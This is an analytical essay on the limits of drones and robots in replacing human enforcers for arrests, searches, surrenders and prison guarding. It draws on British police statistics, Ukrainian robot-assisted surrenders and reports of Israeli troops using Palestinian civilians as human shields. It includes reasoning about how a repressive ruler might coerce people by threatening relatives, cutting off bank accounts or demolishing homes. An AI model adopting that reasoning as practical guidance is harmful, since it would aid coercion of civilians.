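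Even in Ukraine, the presence of civilians limits what commanders will leave to machines. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide whom to kill because children and old people still live where their forces operate. Zinkevych, who is generally enthusiastic about robots, asked how anyone could be sure that AI would tell friend from foe.

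Most people who approach a boundary beside a town or farmland are unarmed. At a Gaza border post, soldiers showed a reporter from Michigan Public a farmer on a tractor and then a man sitting in an olive grove with a motorcycle. They said the second man belonged to Hamas, though a farmer might look the same.

False alarms are as much of a problem here as in surveillance software. In a hypothetical example, if one in 100 people who approach a fence is armed and operators judge 95% of people correctly, they would wrongly identify about five unarmed people as armed for every armed person they spot. If the operators were controlling a machine gun, these mistakes would kill about five people, whereas with a camera they would create extra work for whoever checks the alarms.

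Israel largely avoided having to tell people apart at the Gaza border by barring everyone from a strip that reached up to 300 metres into the territory, according to The National. An operator needed to know only where a person was standing. The rule also cut Gazans off from valuable farmland and exposed those who entered the strip to being shot, and the army drew wide criticism for this.

That rule is harder to apply to crowds. When thousands of people marched on the fence in 2018, the guns on the towers could not replace the soldiers who fired on the marchers. The troops stationed at the Paga post before the October 2023 attack had also dealt mainly with riots along the fence. That experience had taught them little about defending against an army, and The Times of Israel reports that their training did not match a surprise attack along the whole boundary.

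A ruler can close a strip of farmland on an enemy's side of a fence, but not the middle of his own capital, because people have to reach the bakery, the hospital and the ministry every day. His guards there need gates and some way of dealing with the people who come to them. The gates must also stay open for the people he wants inside. If 20 people sit down across the entrance to a power station, the morning shift can't get in. Shooting them would be grossly disproportionate, and if tear gas doesn't move them, someone has to pick them up and carry them away.

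## Arresting people who comply, people who fight and people who go limp

Police who carry a protester away from a gate usually arrest him too. An arrest normally takes six steps: enforcers locate the person, confront him, order him to surrender, take hold of him, cuff him and lead him away. The table shows which steps need hands when he complies, fights or goes limp.

| Step | He obeys | He fights or runs | He goes limp |
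|---|---|---|---|
| Locate | No | No, though they may have to find him again | No |
| Confront | No | Only if he is behind a locked door | Only if he is behind a locked door |
| Order | No | No, but the order fails | No, but the order fails |
| Take hold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cuff | Yes, unless he does it himself | Yes | Yes, though it achieves little |
| Lead away | No, he walks | Yes, unless he gives in once cuffed | Yes, to carry him |

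### When the person obeys

Suppose police want a man for fraud and find him at home. A drone with a loudspeaker tells him to walk to an empty van outside. He gets in and shuts the door, and a remote operator locks it. The van takes him to a cell, he walks in, and an operator locks that door remotely too. The whole arrest is forced self-handling, and nobody touches him. But nobody has searched him, so he may still have a knife.

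Police rarely rely on cooperation alone when they arrest someone. Forces in England and Wales have to report every use of force, including handcuffing a person who holds out his wrists. According to the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025), officers used handcuffs about 575,000 times in the year to March 2025. In 66% of cases the person was compliant, meaning he followed requests and did not resist.

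Some of this is the symbolic cuffing that Bittner noticed, but cuffs also have a practical use. A man who walks quietly towards the van may change his mind when he sees an open gate. A threat has to keep deterring him until the cell door closes, whereas cuffs make it harder for him to fight or escape whatever he decides. He could put them on himself, but someone would have to check that they were locked.

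### When the person fights or runs

Machines are good at following people who run. Tokson describes Chinese patrol robots that trail a wanted person until police arrive. Joh's *Policing Police Robots* mentions a Pentagon request for packs of robots that could "search for and detect a non-cooperative human". But following a runner does not stop him. Sooner or later he goes indoors, and the police have to get him out.

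Arresting someone who fights takes human hands even when a weapon subdues them. An electroshock weapon can drop a person for a few seconds, and an officer has to handcuff them in that time.

Threats work on many people who might otherwise fight. Officers in England and Wales recorded aiming a firearm 6,884 times in the year and firing one four times. Nearly all of these confrontations ended without a shot, although the number of people threatened must be lower than 6,884 because several officers may have aimed at the same man. In each confrontation, officers were close enough to walk up and cuff the man once he gave in. Police could make the same threat with a remotely operated gun, but they could not use it to finish the arrest.

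The Home Office figures are also the best available on how often people resist. The person was non-compliant in 33% of handcuffings, or about 190,000 times. The rate in the American survey was much lower, with officers cuffing about nine people for every one who admitted resisting. But officers have a reason to record resistance, because it justifies what they did, and "non-compliant" presumably also covers people who stiffened their arms or sat down. If the two countries are alike, the true rate is probably between one in nine and one in three.

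There is no official figure for the number of officers a resisted arrest takes, but the British data allow a rough estimate. Each report covers one officer using force on one person. The Home Office estimates that the number of people is about 73% of the number of reports, or about 1.4 officers per person, though only 39% of reports were good enough to use in that estimate. Suppose one officer deals with each person who complies. If a third of the people resist, an average of 1.4 implies about two officers for each of them. But every officer in a struggle files a report, so people who resist make up a larger share of reports than of people. If they account for a third of the reports, the estimate rises to about five officers each.

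Both estimates are too high if two officers sometimes use force on a willing person. They also exclude the officers who stood by or drove the van.

Many of the people police deal with are in no state to weigh a threat. Officers listed alcohol as a factor in 37% of reports. Some people are very young or old. Officers used restraints, mostly handcuffs, in 77% of all reports but in only 32% of those about children under 11 and 58% of those about people aged 65 or over. The Home Office suggests that officers may be choosing gentler alternatives to handcuffs for these groups. Any machine that grips people would also have to handle them more gently.

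### When the person goes limp

Someone who goes limp is easy to take hold of but hard to lift. Cuffs add little because he isn't using his arms. The British statistics don't help here because they leave out force that officers use at designated public order events, where passive resistance is most likely.

Suppose a team of four officers needs ten minutes to carry one person to a van and come back, and so moves six people an hour. If all 890 people arrested in Parliament Square had gone limp, 15 teams, or 60 officers, could have carried them away in ten hours. This doesn't count the officers who held the cordon, drove the vans or booked people in. London's police can find 60 officers for a day, but a ruler whose officers had joined the demonstrators might not, however many drones he had.

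### Surrenders to robots and drones

The best evidence that machines can make people give themselves up comes from the war in Ukraine. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that its drones and ground robots had forced Russian soldiers in Kharkiv province to surrender. Euromaidan Press's *First battlefield capitulation to robots* gives the fullest account, based on the brigade's video and interviews with the operators.

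Ukrainian operators attacked a Russian dugout with a flying drone and then with a ground robot carrying explosives. The blast did not fully destroy the dugout, so they sent a second robot. As it approached, two surviving soldiers put out a piece of cardboard with "We want to surrender" written on it. The operators lowered a small reconnaissance drone to show them where to go, and the men followed it and lay down on the ground. Ukrainian infantry, who had earlier failed to storm the position, moved in after the surrender.

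Zinkevych, whose unit also made the 45-day claim, told Kottasová and colleagues that the operation was the first in which ground robots and drones stormed a position and took prisoners without infantry, a claim they call hard to corroborate. Details of the operation also vary. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) tells a similar story about the same brigade, but with seventeen prisoners and a robot that broadcast an order to surrender or die.

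People eventually took hold of the two soldiers. According to the brigade's post, quoted in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026), flying drones brought the survivors to Ukrainian lines, where they became prisoners "according to the regulations". Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* also says they were taken into custody there. Neither article identifies the soldiers who took them. "Without infantry" therefore describes the assault and the first part of the prisoners' walk, but not the end of the capture.

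President Zelensky made a similar claim in April 2026, saying that unmanned machines alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. Defense One takes him to mean the July 2025 operation. 404 Media notes that he did not name the operation, and that a December assault by another brigade, with about 50 flying drones, would also fit his description.

Soldiers were surrendering to flying drones as early as the 1991 Gulf War. After the American battleship Missouri shelled Iraqi positions on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, the battleship Wisconsin sent a reconnaissance drone over the island. According to the U.S. Navy, the drone flew low on purpose so that the defenders would hear it and know they were targets. Several of them signalled to it that they wanted to surrender. American ground troops captured them later, according to the National Air and Space Museum.

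The table sets these two cases beside more recent ones.

| Surrender | What the machines did | Who took hold of the men |
|---|---|---|
| Faylaka Island, 1991 | A drone flew low over the defenders after shelling | American ground troops, later |
| Kharkiv province, summer 2025 | Robots and drones attacked, then a drone led two men away | Unnamed soldiers at Ukrainian lines |
| A house with signs in its windows, December 2025 | A drone operator relayed instructions to a man inside | Soldiers from a special unit |
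| Pokrovsk area, January 2026 | Three men walked up to an armed ground robot and lay down | Unknown |
| Huliaipole area, reported March 2026 | A ground robot fired a machine gun near Russian soldiers | Soldiers following the robot |
| Donbas, reported October 2026 | Ground robots attacked from behind Russian lines | Ukrainian soldiers, who guarded the column |

All the cases since 2025 rest on claims by Ukrainian forces or manufacturers. The December case comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 occupiers surrendered this winter thanks to UAV-operating units* (2026). *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) bases its account of the case near Pokrovsk on a video from the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid. One of the three men was bleeding. It is unclear from the video whether any Ukrainian soldiers were nearby, but DevDroid's head of research, Oleg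 Fedorishin, suspects that there were, according to Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*.

The men near Huliaipole didn't know they were surrendering to a robot. A Ukrainian officer says in Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026) that they just heard a machine gun close by. They may have assumed, correctly, that there were people behind it.

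Russia makes such claims too. The state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported in June that a Russian drone had helped a Ukrainian soldier in a hopeless position reach Russian lines and surrender.

Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme tells Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone, which leads them to Ukrainian soldiers nearby. In *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), two American military law professors argue that a soldier has surrendered once he raises his hands and follows the drone, because its operator then controls him much as a lone infantryman would. On a stricter view, which they reject, he has not surrendered until ground troops have custody of him.

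They concede that an unarmed drone may not be able to stop a prisoner from escaping. They also doubt that drones alone could give him what the law requires, such as food, shelter and medical care. If he is too badly hurt to walk, someone may have to go and get him. RAND's commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) warns against reading too much into the robots' success and notes that jamming, weather or terrain can cut the link to a ground robot. A prisoner on his way to the lines would then be alone.

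### Why soldiers are easier to capture this way

A soldier in a dugout under attack has unusually strong reasons to surrender. Let *q* be the chance he thinks he has of dying if he stays, and *s* the chance if he surrenders. If *D* is how bad he thinks death would be and *C* how bad captivity would be, he surrenders when (*q* − *s*) × *D* > *C*. For example, if *q* is 80% and *s* is 20%, he surrenders if he thinks captivity is less than 60% as bad as death.

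The prisoners in Donbas were nearly in this position. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes a video in which some of them say they had been eating bark and grass and "didn't want to die in vain". The journalists could not verify the video or the Ukrainian claims.

Both sides also believe the threat, since a soldier who does nothing can expect the attack to continue. The attackers benefit from keeping their word, because Ukraine exchanges prisoners for its own captured soldiers. A robot can also wait for an answer without risking a soldier's life. Fedorishin points out that a man pretending to surrender might set off a grenade, which would kill a soldier sent to collect him but would only destroy a robot.

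Surrendering soldiers who obey are still in danger, often from their own side. The Ukrainian ministry claims that in February 2026 a Russian drone attacked two Russians walking to Ukrainian lines under a drone's escort and killed one of them. ArmyInform's *A Ukrainian drone with a loudspeaker captured five occupiers* (2026) reports that Russian commanders shelled men who were surrendering. Such attacks raise *s* and make surrender less attractive.

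Few soldiers surrendered to drones, even with death as the alternative. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine claims that in the winter of 2025–26 over 100 Russians surrendered through the work of drone units and drones "eliminated" 88,898, or roughly 890 for every surrender. Many of the eliminated soldiers were never offered a chance to surrender, because a drone that explodes on impact cannot take a prisoner, and others may have seen no safe way across. The claimed total for the Donbas operation, more than 250 prisoners, is over twice the figure for the whole winter. Video from that operation shows dozens of men walking through a forest in single file, guarded by Ukrainian soldiers.

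The cases are also a selected sample. Two men came out of the dugout in Kharkiv province, but the brigade did not need to capture any particular soldier. If they had refused to come out, the second robot would have blown up the dugout and the brigade would still have taken the position. Police with a warrant need the person it names, and if he refuses to come out, they fail unless someone goes in to get him.

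### Demonstrators, suspects at home and people who cannot respond

A demonstrator who refuses to get up has little reason to think he will die for it. If he puts the chance at one in a thousand, and thinks he would be safe after giving himself up, the formula predicts he will submit only if arrest is less than a thousandth as bad as death. A night in a cell might meet that condition, but a demonstrator in a police state may expect ten years in prison, which would not.

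A demonstrator may also be glad to make the police carry him, because other people are watching. The Russians in the dugout had no audience to impress and nowhere else to go. A demonstrator can often walk away when a drone orders him into a van, and unless somebody stops him, the order has only dispersed him.

A ruler could raise *q* by shooting some of those who refuse. But the survivors may then doubt that the state will spare people who walk into custody. If the shootings raise *s* as much as they raise *q*, the threat adds nothing.

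Arresting a suspect at home is a mixed case. If he is armed and has already shot someone, he may well believe that police will kill him unless he comes out. A robot at the door has advantages here, because its operator can talk for hours without being in danger and does not need to shoot if he moves a hand towards a pocket. *Policing Police Robots* accepts that robots could make arrests safer for both officers and suspects.

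Most suspects will not expect a drone to shoot them. A man wanted for burglary can ignore it and lock his door, then warn his accomplices and destroy whatever the police came to find. Police could wait until he runs out of food, as the Russians in Donbas apparently did, but a siege of one flat might last weeks and occupy several operators. A state that wanted to arrest a thousand people overnight could not besiege them all. A robot could go in after him, but RAND notes that ground robots on wheels or tracks struggle with obstacles that people climb over, and many flats can only be reached by stairs.

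Threats work even less well on someone who is drunk, ill or suicidal. A very drunk man may agree to come out and then forget why he did. A person having a seizure cannot respond at all, and someone with a severe delusion may take the voice from the drone as proof that people are persecuting him. The police have often come to help these people, so a threat would defeat the purpose of the visit even if the person understood it.

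For a person who wants to die, *D* is zero or less, so a threat of death gives him no reason to obey. It may even encourage him to provoke the police into shooting. Someone he trusts might persuade him over a loudspeaker to put down a knife, and a remote operator could be good at this too. If persuasion fails, someone has to be close enough to take hold of him.

### What a state can do instead of arresting someone

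An arrest stops a person from continuing what he was doing and lets the police question him. It also lets a court try him in person, and his friends know that the state has him and could hurt him. A state that doesn't have people to make arrests has to look for substitutes, each of which achieves only some of this.

The mildest method is a summons, which relies on the person to come to court himself. It costs almost nothing and suits people with a job and a home they don't want to lose. But it gives him warning, so he can flee or get rid of evidence before the hearing. If he stays away, the court can convict him but can't question or jail him.

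Officials can also freeze a person's bank account, block his phone or cancel his travel permit without leaving their desks, much as officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red in 2022. In a city where people pay for everything by phone, this could confine him quite tightly, though he can still talk to his neighbours and friends can feed him. If officials block his phone, the state also loses one of its best ways of knowing where he is and whom he calls. Once cut off, he has little left to lose by joining a protest.

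A crueller method is to threaten his relatives so that he gives himself up to protect them. This is forced self-handling with a different person at risk, and it can work on people who don't fear for themselves. It fails with people who have no close family or whose family has fled. The state must also be able to carry out the threat. It can take away a brother's job from a distance, but to hold him hostage it must again find people to make an arrest, this time of someone who has done nothing. Once the state has harmed the brother, the threat loses most of its force.

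Killing needs the least cooperation from the target. When police in Dallas killed a gunman with a robot in 2016, they gave up any chance of questioning him or putting him on trial. A ruler who used armed drones to kill the organisers of a strike would lose much more, because he could not learn from them who else was involved or where the money came from, or stage a trial to justify himself to the public.

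He would also lose the hostage. While an organiser is alive in a cell, his followers have to consider what might happen to him if they keep striking, and the ruler can offer to release him as part of a deal. Ukrainian soldiers value live prisoners for a similar reason. The officer who described the surrender near Huliaipole said his side welcomes every capture because each one can bring a Ukrainian prisoner home.

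## Searching people, vehicles and homes

Police usually search people they arrest, partly because a man who obeys a drone and walks into a police van may still have a knife in his sock. Searching means finding out whether something is there and, if it is, getting at it. Sensors can often detect an object, but getting at it nearly always takes human hands. Those hands don't have to be an enforcer's.

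How much work sensors save depends on what the enforcers want. Sometimes they only need to know that nobody in a queue is armed, or that no gunman is waiting behind a door. If a reliable sensor finds nothing, the search ends without anyone touching anything. But if they want the gun itself, as evidence for a court or to stop somebody firing it, they still have to retrieve it after a sensor shows that it is in a cupboard.

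| Searched | What sensors or the owner can do | What still needs someone else's hands |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A scanner shows a hard object under his shirt, and he takes it out | Undressing someone who refuses or can't do it himself |
| A phone | Software or the phone company reveals his messages and movements | Taking the handset from someone who won't give it up |
| A car | An X-ray shows a dense package in a door, and the driver opens the boot | Lifting out a heavy load, unscrewing the door panel |
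| A home | A drone films the rooms, and the occupants unlock the doors | Emptying drawers, moving furniture, lifting floorboards |

### Scanners, phones and cars

Airport body scanners already mark spots on an outline of the passenger, and an officer checks those spots by hand. Some scholars expect police robots to carry similar scanners one day, which would show what people have in their pockets. Isaacs and colleagues list this among the risks to privacy.

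A scanner could reduce the number of people officers have to touch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people enter a stadium and one in 100 has a knife. A scanner that detects 90% of the knives and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would send 585 people to be patted down, 90 of them with knives. Officers would touch about 6% of the crowd, and the scanner would miss ten knives. If belts and keys raised the false alarms to 30%, the scanner would flag about 3,060 people. Most of them could take off the belt or empty their pockets and walk through again, which is forced self-handling if they do it because of the guards at the gate. A stadium can turn away someone who won't enter the scanner, but if a prisoner won't undress for a search, somebody has to undress him.

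Phones are easier to search because police usually want only the information on them. Officials can demand call and location records from a phone company without leaving their desks, and the apps that some Uyghurs have to install search the phone itself. But to copy everything on a phone, police generally connect it to an extraction device, so somebody first has to get hold of it. A strong passcode can defeat the device. Officers can take a phone by force, but they need the owner to tell them the passcode, unless the phone unlocks with his face and they can hold it up to him.

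A driver can resist a search of his car, but police can tow it to a workshop and take it apart there, even if he throws away the keys. X-ray machines at border crossings can show mechanics which panel to remove, so they don't have to remove them all. Taking cars apart is a more promising job for future robots than searching flats, because a workshop stays the same from day to day and cars of the same model have the same panels.

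### Frisks by robot

American law allows police to stop someone briefly if they reasonably suspect him of a crime. If they also have reason to think he is dangerous, they may frisk him by patting down his outer clothing. They may reach inside if they feel what might be a weapon. The Supreme Court approved frisks in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) to protect officers during these stops.

Protecting the officer is a much weaker reason for a frisk when the officer is a robot, because its operator may be miles away. Isaacs and colleagues take this argument from the law professor Ric Simmons's *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers* (2020). The Policing Project's *Search*, a set of proposed rules, would therefore bar police from using robots to touch people to find weapons or contraband, except to prevent an imminent risk of death or injury.

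Other people may still be in danger. A man with a knife could attack a passer-by or the officer who comes to collect him, so the robot may only postpone the frisk until someone who needs protecting arrives. Isaacs and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about protective sweeps, the quick checks of a home that police may make during an arrest. They suggest that robots might do sweeps only when officers have reason to believe that someone else is there, because sweeps also protect other people in the house.

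Safety aside, police might also resist losing frisks because a robot that couldn't frisk would collect less evidence. Prosecutors can use what officers find in a lawful frisk.

Under American law, police can conduct a search without touching or entering anything. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that pointing a heat-sensing camera at a house was a search, although in 1986 it had held that looking into a backyard from an aircraft was not. The Policing Project wants police to get a warrant before flying a drone over private property to watch it, since drones are cheaper than manned aircraft and can fly lower and more quietly. It would also require a warrant to send a robot anywhere an officer would need a warrant to go. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to look through the phone of someone they have arrested, although they may empty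 his pockets without one.

A ruler who controls his courts can ignore all this, but he still faces a physical problem. Officers frisk people because they stand close enough to be stabbed. Keeping officers at a distance removes that danger, but it also means nobody is close enough to find a knife by hand.

### Drones and robots at the door

Drones are already good for showing police that they don't need to search. Police in Chula Vista, California, send drones to emergency calls. When a caller reported a man waving a gun, the drone's operator saw that it was a lighter and told the officers who were on their way. The operators closed nearly a quarter of calls without sending anyone, according to police figures that Isaacs and colleagues cite. Only some of the avoided visits would have involved a search.

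A small drone can show that a corridor is empty and film the people in a room. A family in Gaza told Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, that an Israeli army quadcopter entered their house and filmed them while a loudspeaker ordered them to raise their hands. Soldiers then came in, made them undress, took their identity cards and handcuffed the men. The drone may have made entry safer for the soldiers, but they still did everything that involved touching anyone.

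Closed doors stop most small drones, but some ground robots can open them. ITPro's *Boston Dynamics dog-like robots sniff out bombs for Massachusetts police* reports that an earlier version of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, could open a door and go through it. Isaacs and colleagues describe robot arms that open doors and pick things up, but they cite the manufacturer's product page, which is weak evidence of how often this works in a stranger's flat. Still, they consider today's robots usable for protective sweeps and suggest sending one where a suspect may have set traps.

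In 2016, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department also used a robot to take a weapon from a barricaded hostage-taker. The robot had to retrieve only one object, and its importance was obvious. An officer looking for a memory stick may have to handle hundreds of things before he finds it or can say that it isn't there.

Departments don't use these machines routinely. Los Angeles police policy limits the department's robot dog to specific tactical situations and rules out routine patrols, according to Criminal Legal News. The Policing Project would go further and require officers to record a specific reason before using a robot to carry out a search warrant, because an unfamiliar machine can frighten people, which a repressive ruler might count as an advantage.

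### Civilians forced to search for Israeli troops

Some Israeli soldiers in Gaza forced Palestinian civilians to search buildings for them, although the army had drones, armoured bulldozers and a dog unit there. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported this practice in August 2024. In May 2025, the Associated Press' *Israeli use of human shields in Gaza was systematic* added interviews with seven Palestinians who said soldiers had used them this way in Gaza or the West Bank, and with two soldiers who said they had taken part. A third soldier had testified to Breaking the Silence, a group of former Israeli soldiers.

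Ayman Abu Hamadan, 36, told the Associated Press that soldiers held him for 17 days, dressed him in army fatigues and fixed a camera to his forehead. He said they made him search houses and check every hole in the ground for tunnels, and told him they would kill him if he refused. Masoud Abu Saeed said he had to carry a hammer and chain cutters and dig for suspected tunnels. In Orato's *Surviving my nightmare in Gaza* (2024), a man named Basheer says soldiers ordered him to move furniture, open doors and touch things that might hide explosives, and pressed a gun to his head whenever he hesitated.

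A camera can't do these parts of a house search. These men did them under threat, much as in forced self-handling, except that they were searching other people's homes and might have died even if they obeyed.

Some captives could hardly use their hands. In a documentary that the Israeli broadcaster Kan aired in November 2026, a sergeant said his unit took off two captives' blindfolds before sending them into buildings but left their hands cuffed behind their backs. They could still look around or step on a bomb. A soldier whose testimony appears in Common Dreams' *Israeli Military Probing Its Own 'Widespread' Use of Palestinian Human Shields* (2026) compared a captive to an army search dog, saying that if there was a bomb, "he'll set it off, and that's how we find out."

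### Why machines did not do it

A soldier quoted by the American broadcaster KTVZ said his unit at first sent in a dog, or made a hole in the wall with a tank shell or an armoured bulldozer. He said an intelligence officer then brought two Palestinian detainees, aged 16 and 20, and told the troops to use them. Fabian's *In TV documentary, soldiers detail use of Palestinian civilians as human shields* gives a fuller account from the Kan programme, in which soldiers said they found booby traps in nearly every home and ran short of ways to deal with them. Elitzafan Granevich, deputy commander of a reserve brigade, said the dogs had died, engineering vehicles were limited and drones were less common in the army than they are now.

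Soldiers gave reasons other than shortage for using captives, so an army with enough drones might still use them. An officer said that one battalion with a captive worked twice as fast as his own, and that the man searched the cupboards, which a small drone can't do. Nobody has checked the claim about speed, and it comes from a soldier watching another unit. Soldiers who spoke to the Associated Press said the practice also saved ammunition and spared dogs. In *IDF probing 16 cases of troops using human shields in Gaza*, Fabian relays a Haaretz report that troops did something similar more recently in southern Lebanon, where they sent a local person into a building after their dog was injured there.

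Searches by captives were also unreliable. One man went into a building with a camera and found nothing. Troops followed without firing first, and Hamas gunmen ambushed them and killed a soldier. An officer told the Associated Press that soldiers had shot a captive dead as he ran into a house, because they didn't know another unit was using him. The officer also knew of a second captive who died after passing out in a tunnel.

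Using captives took enforcers' time as well. Soldiers caught many of them at checkpoints on evacuation routes, where the army was separating suspects from civilians. A major said his men chose people whom the screening had cleared, because the soldiers didn't want to live in the same building as a terrorist. The sergeant's platoon, in which nobody spoke Arabic, kept its two captives overnight and had to take them to the toilet because their hands were cuffed.

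So a force can use people from outside its ranks for this work, and their loyalty doesn't matter, but it needs soldiers willing to catch, guard and threaten them. One soldier told the Associated Press that his unit tried to refuse to do this in mid-2024, but commanders said it had no choice. According to the Kan documentary, the practice later ended on the initiative of low-ranking soldiers.

### What the army says

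The Israeli army says its orders prohibit using civilians as shields or forcing them to take part in operations. It told the Associated Press it was investigating several cases, but did not answer questions about how widespread the practice was. By November 2026, according to Haaretz, it had opened 16 criminal investigations, ten in Gaza and six in the West Bank, and had not prosecuted any soldiers. A military source confirmed to the Spanish news agency EFE that the army was examining whether the practice had been more widespread (ABC Color, *El Ejército israelí investiga el alcance del uso de palestinos como escudos*, 2026). After the documentary, an army spokesman stressed the complexity of the fighting and accused terrorist organisations of exploiting the population (Israel National News, *IDF spokesman responds to report maligning soldiers*, 2026).

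Nobody knows how many people soldiers used in this way, because units did not properly document it. One officer told the Associated Press that every infantry unit was doing it by the end of his nine months in Gaza. The Lieber Institute's *“Active” Human Shielding and the Law of Armed Conflict* calls the extent of the practice uncertain but the number of reports especially troubling.

The army does allow a narrower use of detainees. Under strict rules, the Shin Bet security agency and a military intelligence unit may use them on particular missions, for instance to have a captured Hamas member point out a tunnel. The detainee's knowledge saves others from searching for the tunnel.

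The Associated Press's *A Palestinian was shot, beaten and tied to an Israeli army jeep* reports that for decades before the war, Israeli troops ordered Palestinians to remove suspicious objects from roads and to call people out of their homes for arrest. In 2005, Israel's Supreme Court ordered the army to stop using Palestinians as shields. More recently, a 14-year-old in the West Bank told CBS News that soldiers beat him and his nine-year-old cousin to make them search a four-storey building.

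### Destroying a building instead of searching it

A force that doesn't care what happens to a house or the people in it can avoid searching it. Several of the army's ways of checking for bombs damaged the building, since a tank shell meant to set off a booby trap also knocks down a wall. Abu Hamadan said that once he had cleared a building, soldiers entered it to damage or destroy it.

A force choosing between searching a house and destroying it compares what it might lose. Let *e* be the burden of searching, including the danger to its own people, *v* the value it puts on the house and its occupants, and *p* the chance of recovering something worth *r*. The force loses less by destroying the house when *e* > *v* + *p* × *r*. If *e* is 10, *v* is 1, and there is a 5% chance of finding papers worth 40, the right-hand side is 3 and the force destroys the house. If there is the same chance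 of finding a hostage whom it values at 1,000, the right-hand side is 51 and it searches. The Israeli army faced this choice in Gaza, where it was trying to recover hostages and the bodies of those who had died.

Robots that could search a house properly would lower *e*, and so weaken the case for demolishing houses or sending in captives. Until then, a ruler who puts *v* near zero can demolish houses instead of searching them, which a police force can't do. This works best against an enemy population in a war. In his own capital, the flats next door may belong to his officials, and secret police searching a writer's desk want the letters in it and the names of the people who wrote them, which a shell would destroy.

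He could instead threaten to destroy a house unless the family brings out what he wants. That needs no one at the door, provided the family has it and believes that handing it over will save the house. A family with no weapons has nothing to bring out, and it cannot prove that it has none unless someone goes in to look.

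## Guarding and escorting prisoners

After enforcers arrest and search someone, they usually have to hold him. An arrest may take an hour, but a ten-year sentence lasts more than 87,000 hours. Locks confine him for most of that time, but he also needs food, and treatment when he falls ill, and somebody has to deal with him when the door opens.

### What prison officers do

American correctional officers count prisoners, watch them, inspect locks and window bars, search cells and serve meals, according to the task list in *Correctional Officers and Jailers*. The table shows how much of such work machines or the prisoners themselves could do.

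| Task | What a machine or the prisoner can do | What still needs someone's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Cameras or wrist tags count people | Checking on a prisoner who doesn't stir |
| Watching | Cameras and microphones cover the cells | Nothing, until something happens |
| Locking | One officer works many doors from a control room | Freeing a jammed or damaged lock |
| Feeding | Prisoners cook, and each takes his own tray | Feeding someone too ill to eat unaided |
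| Moving | He walks through doors that open ahead of him | Carrying someone who won't walk |
| Searching a cell | A scanner checks him on the way in | Stripping the bed, emptying his belongings |
| Medical care | A doctor talks to him by video, and he takes his own pills | Examining him, dressing wounds, lifting him |
| Stopping a fight | An operator shouts a warning or releases an irritant | Separating people who carry on, treating the injured |
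| Preventing suicide | A camera or heart-rate sensor raises the alarm | Going in and reviving him |

The task in the last row allows the least delay, because a person who has stopped breathing can suffer brain damage within minutes. Better alarms help only if someone is close enough to reach the prisoner in time.

California's commission on prison officer training (CPOST) surveyed 4,705 officers and supervisors, nearly all of them in 35 state prisons, for its *Correctional Officer Occupational Analysis* (2023). It identified 112 important tasks in 17 groups. The group for observing prisoners contains 14 tasks, transporting them 12, searching and securing 11, and using force only four. (The groups add up to 137, so some tasks presumably appear twice.) These counts are a poor guide to how officers spend their time, since watching a yard may take a whole shift and a search ten minutes. The posts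 that respondents held are a better guide, though still a rough one.

| Post | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of a housing unit | 1,062 | 22.6% |
| Escort and security patrol | 658 | 14.0% |
| Control rooms | 385 | 8.2% |
| Yard and gym | 318 | 6.8% |
| Transport | 155 | 3.3% |
| Towers, gun rail and fence patrol | 109 | 2.3% |
| Gates | 86 | 1.8% |

Remote guns and cameras could most easily replace guards in the towers and along the fence, but only about one respondent in 43 worked there. More than twice as many, 255, held posts escorting prisoners to medical care. That number may be unusually high because a federal court has overseen medical care in California's prisons since the 2000s.

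A post that must be staffed at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week. If an officer works 40 hours a week and loses a fifth of them to leave, illness and training, the post needs about five officers. A prison could therefore cut about five jobs for each such post it automates.

Most officers on the cell-block floor rely on presence. According to the State of Oregon, officers in its direct-supervision blocks work unarmed and often alone, with a device for calling help. They resemble the Peterborough support officers, who deterred people partly because they could summon constables. A camera and a loudspeaker might do some of this work if a team could still come to help.

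Guards most need a team when a prisoner refuses to move. American prisons commonly send about five officers into the cell of someone who won't come out, close to the one officer per limb that London police used in Parliament Square. Hunger strikers are even harder to handle. To keep one alive against his will, a prison has to hold him down and feed him through a tube, since it can't make him eat by threatening to kill him.

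### Rules for handling captured soldiers

Soldiers who capture an enemy have to do a shorter version of this work, often near the fighting. The US Army taught it as "five S's and a T". A military police manual reproduced by The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, explains each one.

| Step | What it involves | Does it need hands? |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding weapons and papers | Yes, though he can empty his own pockets first |
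| Silence | Stopping captives from talking to each other | No, unless he keeps talking |
| Segregate | Separating captives by rank, sex, nationality and status | No, if they walk where told |
| Speed | Moving them off the battlefield quickly | No, if they can walk |
| Safeguard | Protecting them and treating the wounded | Yes, for medical care |
| Tag | Recording when, where and how a unit captured them | Only to fasten the label, and he could tie it on himself |

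The U.S. Marine Corps now teaches search, tag, report, evacuate, segregate and safeguard, or "STRESS", according to its *Detainee Handling*. Both versions start with the search, and every later step is safer if the captive has no weapon.

The Army's standard for that search, as copied in the Army Study Guide's *Search a Detainee*, gives the searcher a guard, disposable restraints and, if possible, an interpreter. A remotely operated gun could in principle replace the guard, and software could replace the interpreter, but the searcher has to be there in person. When a drone leads a prisoner to its own side's lines, the soldiers who meet him therefore have to search him, and they take the risk that the drone's operator avoided.

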